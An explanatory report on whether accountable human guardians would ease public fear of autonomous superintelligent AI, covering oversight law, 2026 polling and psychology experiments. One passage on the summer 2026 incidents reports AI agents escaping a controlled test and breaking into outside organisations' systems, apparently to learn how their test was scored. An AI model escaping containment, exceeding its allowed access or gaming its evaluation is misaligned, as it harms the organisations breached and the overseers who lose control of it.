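# Public fear of autonomous superintelligent AI, and whether accountable human oversight reassures

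## What is meant by an autonomous superintelligence and an accountable human guardian?

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An autonomous AI system can choose and carry out actions without a human approving each one. Many people fear a system with both properties because it could act against human interests and might be very hard to stop. A common proposal is to give each such system an accountable human guardian, a particular person who has authority over the system and must answer for what it does.

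A guardian might make a system safer and also make people less afraid of it, but either effect can occur without the other. People can be reassured by a guardian who controls nothing, or still fear a system that its guardian controls well. Finding out whether the proposal reassures people therefore requires fairly strict definitions of several words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech and in some research.

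### Superintelligence and autonomy

Writers differ slightly on how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a physicist's essay against building such systems, uses "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. Even full AGI is a very high threshold, because the nearest human equivalent would be a large group of leading experts working together.

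Autonomy is a matter of degree. Aguirre's spectrum runs from passive tools, which supply information and leave the user to act, to agents that act with little outside input or oversight.

A system can be autonomous or superintelligent without being both. One that knew more science, law and strategy than any human expert but only answered questions would be superintelligent but not autonomous, because a person would still have to read each answer and decide to act on it. A trading program could be autonomous without being superintelligent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely at Google DeepMind, points out that no technical obstacle prevents someone from letting an AI trade stocks without human confirmation, using bank accounts that it controls itself. Such a program could lose a fortune overnight even if it were worse than a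 competent broker at everything.

The range of things an AI can do also matters, particularly to whoever is responsible for it. A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but, as Aguirre observes, it generally does nothing except play chess, so the person in charge of it knows roughly what the job involves. With general-purpose AI, the range of tasks, the kinds of behaviour and the results can all be unpredictable, so the guardian of an autonomous superintelligence would be answerable for things that nobody could list in advance.

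Aguirre also separates autonomy from obedience. An obedient system does what its user wants, whereas a "sovereign" one follows its own goals and constraints, perhaps for the common good. He calls an obedient autonomous agent "a concept in tension" because independence of action and independence of purpose tend to go together. But he does not rule such systems out, and he sees uses for them. The guardian proposal requires a system of this kind, which acts by itself but stops when its guardian tells it to.

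### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight means that a person reviews, monitors or can stop what an AI system does. That person's role can vary widely. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, uses a common distinction between a human "in" the loop, who takes part in every decision, and a human "on" the loop, who monitors the system's overall operation. With the trading program, a human in the loop would confirm each trade before it went through, while a human on the loop would watch the trades as they happened and could halt them. Policy writers often add a human "in command", who has authority over the whole deployment. This person decides whether to run the program, in which markets and with how much money, and can withdraw it, but may never look at a single trade.

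Laux's own classification sorts overseers by when they can affect the outcome. First-degree overseers can change the system's initial decision, while second-degree overseers review it afterwards, for example by checking logs, and can only correct it. Later correction may be enough for a bad trade, but it would not help against an irreversible act, and most of the disasters that people associate with superintelligence are irreversible.

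A system is by definition not autonomous if a human approves every decision, so the guardian of an autonomous superintelligence has to be someone who monitors or commands it. A member of the public who hears that "a human is in charge" may well picture someone who approves every decision.

Human approval can also be a formality. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to "solely" automated decisions, and Laux reports the criticism that an organisation might escape this rule by adding a person who merely rubber-stamps the machine's output. Designers also do not always give the human the final say. Some aircraft manufacturers let the automated flight system overrule the pilot to prevent human error, while others let the pilot overrule the system.

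### Accountability and the guardian

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. To describe a case, one has to specify who answers to whom, for what, and with what consequence. Suppose the trading program ruins a pension fund. The head of the trading desk might have to answer to a financial regulator for letting it run without a loss limit, and might lose the right to trade. If the same person answered only to the firm's board, the pensioners would have much less reason to feel reassured.

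For Leibo and colleagues, an accountable party must have "addressability", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. People are addressable through their bodies, names and identity papers, and companies through their registrations and headquarters. According to the same paper, a sanction can deter others, satisfy a human need for justice after harm, take a faulty system out of operation, or bring about reform. How much a party stands to lose is also a choice. Roman law let a slave owner set up a separate fund, the *peculium*, with which a slave could do business, and capped the owner's liability at the fund's value. Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern counterpart in which AI agents must have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they may cause.

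A guardian has this kind of accountability together with authority over the system. Leibo and colleagues discuss a proposal very close to this, as a simpler alternative to treating AI systems as legal persons: the law could demand that every legally operating AI have an identifiable, responsible human or corporation as its owner or guardian. (If a corporation can fill the role, the public may still have no individual to point to.)

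Owner and guardian are different roles in law. An owner has rights over property, usually including the right to transfer, modify or destroy it, and is the party others hold responsible for it. A guardian has a fiduciary duty to a ward, meaning a duty to act for the ward's benefit. Under guardianship, the AI becomes a limited kind of person, and the guardian manages its affairs much as a board of directors manages a corporation's.

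A child's legal guardian protects the child, but people who fear an AI system want someone to protect them from it. An owner has more useful powers, since an owner can alter or destroy the system, but ownership alone does not oblige the owner to put strangers' interests first. The guardian these people have in mind would need an owner's powers and a duty to the public, and neither role includes both as Leibo and colleagues describe them. They also consider the proposal insufficient, mainly because human sponsors can disclaim control or disappear.

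### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European Union law already provides for a weaker version of the guardian. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include those with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and safety components of certain regulated products. The current text of Article 14 appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

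The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

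Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. The organisation using the system (the deployer) may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

A companion provision requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act's preamble adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). Laux complained that the 2021 draft demanded effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. The final article still prescribes no particular qualification for an overseer.

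Compared with the guardian, the Article 14 overseer has a good deal of power but very little accountability. Deployers must assign the job to actual people, but the Act's logging rules require a record of who they are only in the biometric case, where the log must identify whoever verified the result. Providers must set out the responsibilities of management and staff in an internal accountability framework. The penalties fall on "operators", which include providers and deployers. An employee who fails to press the stop button may have to answer to an employer, but Article 14 gives the public no claim on that person. Whether Article 14 applies also depends on how a system is used rather than how intelligent it is, so it would cover a superintelligent system only if that system had a high-risk use.

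As of October 2026, the duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, sets the start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

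### Fear, perceived risk, trust and acceptance

Fear is the emotional response to a threat, though most surveys measure it only as stated worry or concern. Perceived risk is a person's judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. Acceptance is a person's willingness to use a technology, or to let others use it on them or in their society. Measuring only acceptance can miss fear. A nervous flyer, for example, may judge a crash extremely unlikely, trust the airline and board the plane, but still spend the flight terrified.

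*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychological research, uses the common definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. It distinguishes trust from the judgement that the party is trustworthy and from the behaviour that may follow. People sometimes say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or because they see a high risk in using it. Conversely, in a cross-cultural preprint that the review describes, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their own judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either. Neither stated trust nor use is therefore a reliable measure of fear.

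Much of the trust in a guardian would have to be institutional trust, meaning willingness to rely on an organisation or office whose conduct people cannot check for themselves. Such trust is warranted only if it matches how reliable the guardian is. Laux argues of oversight in general that if the overseer is ineffective, people's trust in the system is misplaced and may harm them.

Wanting human control is different from being reassured by it. A person who tells a pollster that humans must always be able to switch AI off may be demanding this out of a fear that no off switch would remove.

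### How a guardian could reassure

Reassurance is a fall in fear or perceived risk that comes from learning of a safeguard. A guardian reassures people only if they learn that the guardian exists, believe that the guardian can control the system and will act in their interest, and fear the system less as a result.

The beliefs about control and motive resemble what Everett and colleagues call performance trust, which concerns ability and reliability, and moral trust, which concerns good intentions and sincerity. They write about trust in AI itself, but the distinction has roots in older work on trust between people, so applying it to a human guardian seems reasonable. People can have much of one kind of trust and little of the other. For example, autonomous weapons could be more efficient than human soldiers, yet people strongly distrust their use in military strikes, largely because they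 see the weapons as less moral. Similarly, an engineer who works for the system's developer might convince people of her competence but leave them doubting her loyalty, while a respected judge might have the opposite problem.

Belief in control includes perceived oversight adequacy, the belief that someone competent has properly checked the system's work. People may find it hard to keep this belief once the system outperforms the person checking it.

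The share of people who could be reassured shrinks at each step. As an invented example, suppose 80% of a population hear of the guardian, 60% of those believe the guardian controls the AI, 60% of those also trust the guardian's motive, and half of that last group feel less afraid. This route then reassures about 14% of the population (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5), even though at least half of those who reached each step passed it.

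Everett and colleagues note that people form impressions of competence and morality from minimal cues, often automatically, so some may relax at the mere mention of a human in charge without forming any view about that person's control over the system. Others who were not worried before may take the need for a guardian as a sign of danger. To test the effect on fear directly, researchers could tell a random half of a sample about the guardian and then compare how afraid the two halves are. Asking people only whether they want human control, or would accept a system that had it, cannot show whether their fear has changed.

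## How many people fear AI acting on its own?

Most American adults say they worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, and most see at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity. But only about a quarter of voters say extinction is likely, and very few name AI among the issues that matter most to them. People also tend to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

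### The polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

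The same poll asked people which of two threats concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

Neither the 73% nor the 33% measures how many Americans fear autonomous AI. The survival question doesn't specify how the threat would arise, so it also counts people who are thinking of, say, a terrorist using AI to design a virus. The choice between threats shows only which one worries a person more. People terrified of both had to pick one, and the 33% would include someone who is slightly uneasy about agents but untroubled by misuse.

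CBS News and the polling firm YouGov avoided this problem by asking about each threat separately. In their survey of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. This is the most direct evidence on how common the fear of autonomous AI is. It also suggests that many of the people who chose misuse in the Quinnipiac poll probably worry about autonomous AI too.

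A *Politico* poll asked 2,064 adults how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The London firm Public First conducted it online on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk: 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Futurism's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), which leaves about 15% who gave another answer or none. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, but the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

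These questions refer to "future AI systems", "AI models" or "advanced AI", which respondents could take to mean anything from next year's chatbot to a superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll from a year earlier, used the term "superhuman AI". It is based on interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, who were asked about the risks and benefits of such systems, their likely timing, and whether developers should slow down or pause until they have proved them safe. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its poll deserves more caution than one from a university or a news agency. People can also support a pause out of ordinary prudence as well as fear, so support for one doesn't directly measure fear.

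### Views on the pace of development

Questions about how fast AI is developing measure fear of autonomy even less directly, though news reports often present the two together. In a poll by the Associated Press (AP) and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, dates the poll to 24–28 September and reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

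A person can think AI is developing too fast because of its effect on jobs, electricity bills or schoolchildren's homework. AP spoke to a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator*, a film in which robots kill people. He could have given the same poll answer, "too fast", with either his job or killer robots in mind.

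Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. When *Politico* asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing for the sake of the benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. A Quinnipiac University poll offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. In the CBS survey, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue would apparently accept slower development.

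In a four-day online poll that ended on 20 September, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether a slowdown would be good. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% said it would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Almost a third were unsure or did not answer, so opinion is less settled than the headline figures suggest.

### How the wording changes the answer

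Poll results on human extinction vary widely, largely because pollsters ask different questions. In early 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll for the magazine *The Argument* on how likely AI was to cause extinction. The table compares these two polls with the September polls.

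| What people were rating | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned; 38% very concerned |
| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | *Politico*, in The Express Tribune, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | 63% at least moderate; 37% at least significant; 17% almost certain |
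| Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, early 2026 | 41% very or somewhat concerned; 14% very concerned |
| Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |

People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% could truthfully tell one pollster that they are very concerned and another that extinction is unlikely.

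The verbs also matter. AI "could potentially threaten" human survival even if people defeat the threat, whereas a technology that "will cause" the end of the human race leaves no such way out. YouGov's question covers every technology, including nuclear weapons, and on that ground alone it should have drawn more concern than a question about AI. It drew much less. (The polls also took place months apart, so wording may not explain the whole gap.)

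"Moderate risk" has no fixed meaning either. One respondent may use it for a 1% chance and another for a 40% chance. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous, because a person can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to do so. That reading would help explain why 17% chose the most extreme answer in September, even though only 27% of voters had called extinction likely in early summer.

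The share of people who say AI does more harm than good can fall when a survey offers a middle option. In March 2026, 55% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In that survey, 52% chose the middle option and 39% said that AI does more harm. Gallup asked about AI in general rather than about daily life, but the middle option probably accounts for much of the difference.

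Extinction also ranks low when the same people rate several worries. In the YouGov survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance, compared with 41% who were concerned about the end of the human race. When AP-NORC asked about government priorities, about as many people gave high importance to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways, so the worries are hard to separate even within one person.

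The Chapman Survey of American Fears asks people how afraid they are of many different things, so fear of AI can be compared with fear of dangers unrelated to technology. Its 2026 edition, conducted on 7–21 April with 1,221 adults, was the first to include questions specifically about AI. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, says that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, which ranked third. Harm to the economy from AI ranked seventh, at 49.7%. Corrupt government officials ranked first (61.1%) and a new world war second (58%), while 51.8% feared a loved one's serious illness. Both AI fears in the top ten concern damage to society, and neither mentions a system acting on its own.

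### Why stated concern need not mean strong or daily fear

Nearly half of the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll were only "somewhat" concerned. Someone with very little fear could give that answer to an interviewer who has just raised human survival. Some respondents will never have considered the question and will form a view on the spot. But these effects probably don't explain all of the concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March edition of the same poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

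People who expect a catastrophe do not necessarily treat it as a priority. In the poll for *The Argument*, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about one in 14 of those who expect extinction ranked AI that high. Some may leave it out because paying the rent is more urgent, or because no candidate offers to do anything about AI, so Jain goes too far in concluding that such voters "don't care". But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a quarter of the electorate lives in dread of AI.

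Respondents also worry more about danger to people in general than about danger to themselves. In March, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete, and 10% were very concerned. The comparison with human extinction is imperfect because extinction would kill the respondent too. Still, people may be as detached in their beliefs about humanity's future as in their beliefs about the labour market.

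Many people use AI despite worrying about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in an August survey, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users. The gap was somewhat larger in the Chapman survey, where 46% of weekly users and 55% of people who never use AI were afraid of its effect on politics. People who are less afraid may be more willing to use AI, so neither result shows that using it reduces fear.

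The Rutgers and Chapman questions come closer to measuring fear than the usual question about concern, because they are about emotions. But an answer of "worried" or "very afraid" does not show how often someone feels that way. To measure daily fear, pollsters would have to ask how often people think about the danger and whether it disturbs their sleep or changes their plans.

Polls could also miss some fear. People who feel powerless may stop thinking about a threat even if they still believe it is serious. The Minnesota truck driver told AP, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He might rank AI low among political issues for that reason.

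### A comparison with Russia

These polls cover only the United States, and their results may not hold elsewhere. A Russian survey by the science site Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online a more direct question about whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called such fears definitely justified, 41% called them probably justified, 31% thought them exaggerated, and 10% could not say. It dates the survey to 3–6 November 2026.

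The resulting 59% is similar to several of the American figures, but the question asks whether a fear is justified rather than whether the respondent has it. A calm person can think that other people's fears are justified. But the question also offers "exaggerated" as an equally acceptable answer, so it probably pushes people towards agreement less than a question that asks only how concerned they are.

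Older Russians took the danger more seriously, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. The AP-NORC poll found the opposite pattern in the United States, where 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or over thought AI was developing too fast. But American polls differ on age. In a survey by *The Economist* and YouGov from 29 May to 1 June (YouGov, 2026), 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. These age gaps are therefore weak evidence of differences between countries.

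### Opinion before and after the 2026 incidents

*Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Liang and Lee, 2017), an early attempt to measure this fear, found that about 26% of the 1,541 American adults in its sample had a heightened level of fear. Comparing that figure with the polls of 2026 does not show that fear has doubled or tripled, because the study combined robots with AI and counted people with heightened fear, whereas the polls mostly count anyone who admits to some concern.

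Attitudes were already worsening before the incidents of summer 2026. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. YouGov (2025) found growing concern during 2025 that AI would end the human race. Gallup's "more harm than good" figure rose sharply from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but that only returned it to about its 2023 level of 40%.

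In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. At first neither company knew what had happened. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Later that month Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). By late September the list of targets also included research institutions and several government agencies, according to Pointer, and OpenAI had cancelled the October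 release of its latest model over safety concerns.

Despite these events, the available comparisons show little change in public opinion of AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share expecting more good than harm stayed at 34%. The polls had margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the difference between them has a margin of nearly five points. The true change in the share expecting more harm could therefore be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. The question is also about daily life, so someone could become much more afraid of rogue agents without changing their answer.

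Answers about the pace of development look just as flat, but differences between the polls probably reflect the pollsters' methods more than events. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey, 63% said "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. However, 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Excluding the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75%, which implies a drop of about ten points by September. A YouGov poll of 9–11 May found 71% saying "too fast", which is higher than AP-NORC's figure after the incidents.

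In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. But a three-point change is within sampling error, and the August poll was also taken after the Hugging Face attack.

Comparing polls that asked different questions can produce a much larger apparent change. YouGov's 41% early in the year and Quinnipiac's 73% in September came from questions about different things, so the 32-point gap doesn't show that concern about human extinction rose by that much.

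Even asking the same question before and after the incidents could not isolate their effect. Nearly everyone in the country had access to the same news, so there is no comparison group of otherwise similar people who missed it. Other developments in the same weeks could also have raised fear. An Anthropic researcher resigned in public, saying that AI could wipe out humanity, and a colleague put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. The heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed that news. Data centres had also become an issue in the midterm election campaign. Fear could also have been rising already.

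An unchanged poll result is no easier to interpret. The incidents may have frightened some people while others grew more comfortable with AI by using it. To detect these offsetting changes, pollsters would have to interview the same people twice instead of drawing a new sample each time.

Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) re-interviewed a panel of 1,241 people first questioned in February and March, but the second round ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that repeated surveys with consistent wording are also scarce, and most polls capture only a single moment. A better test would ask the same people, before and after an incident, how afraid they were of AI acting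 on its own, and would record whether they had heard about the incident.

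## Why does a machine that acts on its own frighten people?

Experiments show fairly consistently that people see machines as more threatening when they learn that the machines act on their own, although the effect is small in the largest of them. The threat includes harm to people's bodies and livelihoods, and to their sense of what makes humans special. Even a guardian with full control over a machine may do little to reduce that last harm.

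### Robots that could disregard commands

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, came close to testing the fear of a runaway machine. They showed American participants a video of robots performing various tasks. They described the robots to one group as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to the other as able only to follow commands. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a survey of the field, reports a sample of 176 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

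Participants then rated how much robots threaten people's safety, jobs or resources (realistic threat) and human identity and distinctiveness (identity threat, which some researchers call symbolic threat). The distinction comes from integrated threat theory, which is about how human groups see one another. According to *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Gray, Yam and colleagues, a group faces a realistic threat if others might impoverish it and a symbolic threat if they might ban its religion.

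The people who saw the disobedient robots rated robots in general as more threatening in both ways. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

To find out why, Złotowski and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable. In this case, the video might make people feel threatened, which might then turn them against robots. Both kinds of threat accounted for part of the effect, and realistic threat often accounted for more of it. But the researchers randomised only the video, so the link between feeling threatened and disliking robots is a correlation. Someone who already disliked robots could have rated them as threatening for that reason.

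The experiment also does not show whether independence or disobedience caused the alarm, because the more threatening robots had both. Neither group saw a robot that acts by itself but stops when told to, which is the kind a guardian would need. Good evidence that a system always obeys its guardian might remove much of the alarm if disobedience caused most of it, but would help less if independence was enough by itself.

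### How large the effect is

A newer and much larger set of experiments is a better guide to the size of the effect. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gave 2,702 American adults descriptions of Corion, an invented AI assistant that does calculations and summarises information. Three of the four experiments varied Corion's autonomy.

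In the first of these, about half of the 254 people read that Corion acted completely independently of others. For example, it had turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, abandoned its calculations and started reading about wind and heat. The rest read that Corion could not turn itself on and did not act independently.

Participants noticed the difference, rating the independent Corion's autonomy at 75 on average and the other version's at 12 on a scale from 0 to 100. But their agreement that AI may harm people differed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the independent Corion would see more harm in AI about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect was smaller in the two later experiments, at about 0.24 standard deviations among 741 people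 and 0.11 among 1,451.

Small effects like these are easy to miss. If Złotowski and colleagues divided their sample evenly and the true effect was 0.28, they had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting it. Small studies that detect a small effect also tend to overestimate it. But a robot that can ignore orders is probably more alarming than an assistant that reads about the weather, so the true effect in their experiment may have been larger than 0.28.

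For the same reason, the Corion results probably understate how people would react to a superintelligence. Corion did nothing dangerous. The harm questions were about robots and AI in general, so a person could find Corion slightly creepy without changing their mind about AI as a whole. The harm scale also doesn't separate realistic threat from identity threat, so it cannot show which of them autonomy increased.

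Autonomy also did not increase support for bans on advanced AI, even though people who saw more harm in AI tended to favour bans. This seems to conflict with the opposition to research that Złotowski and colleagues found, but one of the bans was on "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with whether an assistant can turn itself on.

Autonomy can also appeal to people. In *Robocalypse?*, an experiment with 163 German university students, those who read about a more autonomous robot said they felt more torn about it. The difference lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for other factors, and these students did not report a larger number of conflicting thoughts and feelings.

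### Losing control and losing uniqueness

*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* points out that researchers use "autonomy" in different senses. It can mean that the user has less control, or that the machine has a sophisticated mind. Someone who avoids an autonomous robot might be reacting to either.

In *Stay back, clever thing!*, Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019) had 125 participants meet a virtual reality character in a laboratory. Participants believed the character was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Those who felt less control over the situation felt more threatened, as did those who cared more about human uniqueness. People who felt more threatened were also more averse to the system. Liebold and colleagues treat the concern about control as immediate, because it involves one's own physical safety, and the concern about human uniqueness as more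 abstract.

This evidence is correlational. The researchers used path analysis, which checks whether a proposed chain of causes fits the correlations in the data. A chain can fit well even if some of its links run the other way. For example, a participant who found the character frightening might have felt less in control as a result. An anxious temperament could also make someone feel less in control, more threatened and more averse. The study is consistent with the idea that giving people control would reduce their fear, but it doesn't show that it would.

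People also bring up threats to human identity without prompting. Ferrari et al. describe an analysis of spontaneous comments by 900 Japanese respondents who had watched videos of human-like robots in everyday situations. Many feared that the robots would threaten human relations and identity. Many also feared that someone would use the robots for evil, which is a fear of what people might do with robots rather than of robots acting on their own.

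An experiment on café robots came closer to testing supervision. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on eerie machines and trust, reports that 369 people watched videos of robots that were either fully autonomous or did limited tasks under human supervision. The robots also varied in how human they looked. People were least willing to use the most human-looking robot, especially when it was autonomous, and identity threat helped explain their reluctance.

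But the supervised robot also did less, so its narrower job could account for some of the difference. Willingness to be served coffee by a robot also measures acceptance rather than fear. One of the statements meant to measure identity threat was "I feel that this service robot threatens my existence". Some people could agree with it because they feared for their lives or jobs, which would make identity threat look more important than it is.

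People sometimes prefer to have less control. Chanseau (2019) compared robots that worked automatically with robots that left part of the task to the user. Participants felt more in control when they did part of the task, but they preferred the automatic robot for carrying biscuits. They did not want a robot to choose the date of a doctor's appointment, which they considered the most critical of the study's four tasks, because it made them feel infantilised. Few decisions could be more critical than those of a superintelligence, so people would presumably want a great deal of control over it.

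### Seeing a mind in a machine

"Mind perception" is psychologists' term for the judgement that something has a mind. They often divide it into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. People can perceive either in a machine without believing it is conscious in the way they are.

Agents are unsettling because their goals may conflict with yours. Gray and colleagues argue that people are very quick to detect agents because missing a real one is far more harmful than seeing one that isn't there. Mistaking a rock for a cougar wastes only a moment, but failing to recognize a real cougar can be fatal. When a machine starts working without an instruction, people have a reason to see it as an agent and may start to wonder about its intentions.

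Machines that seem to have feelings unsettle people for a different reason. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori warned that robots could repel people if they looked almost but not quite human, an effect he called the uncanny valley. Stein and MacDorman, in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, describe an "uncanny valley of mind", in which people recoil from machines that think, behave or feel too much like humans. One explanation is that emotion, empathy and creativity are among the abilities people think make humans special.

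Pauketat and colleagues also varied whether Corion had sensations and moods, to separate the effect of feeling from that of autonomy. In the experiment that varied only feeling, people who read that Corion had feelings saw more harm in AI, by 0.32 standard deviations. This effect disappeared in the two experiments that described autonomy and feeling separately, but the effect of autonomy remained.

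A likely explanation is that people who read only about Corion's feelings assumed it was also more autonomous, since they rated its autonomy much higher, by 1.64 standard deviations. If this is right, a machine that feels frightens people mainly because they expect it to act on its own. But the news about AI also changed between the experiments, so the explanation is unproven.

Seeing a mind in a machine can also make people kinder to it. In the first experiment, people who read about the autonomous Corion agreed more strongly that AI systems deserve respectful treatment, and this effect (0.44 standard deviations) was larger than the effect on perceived harm.

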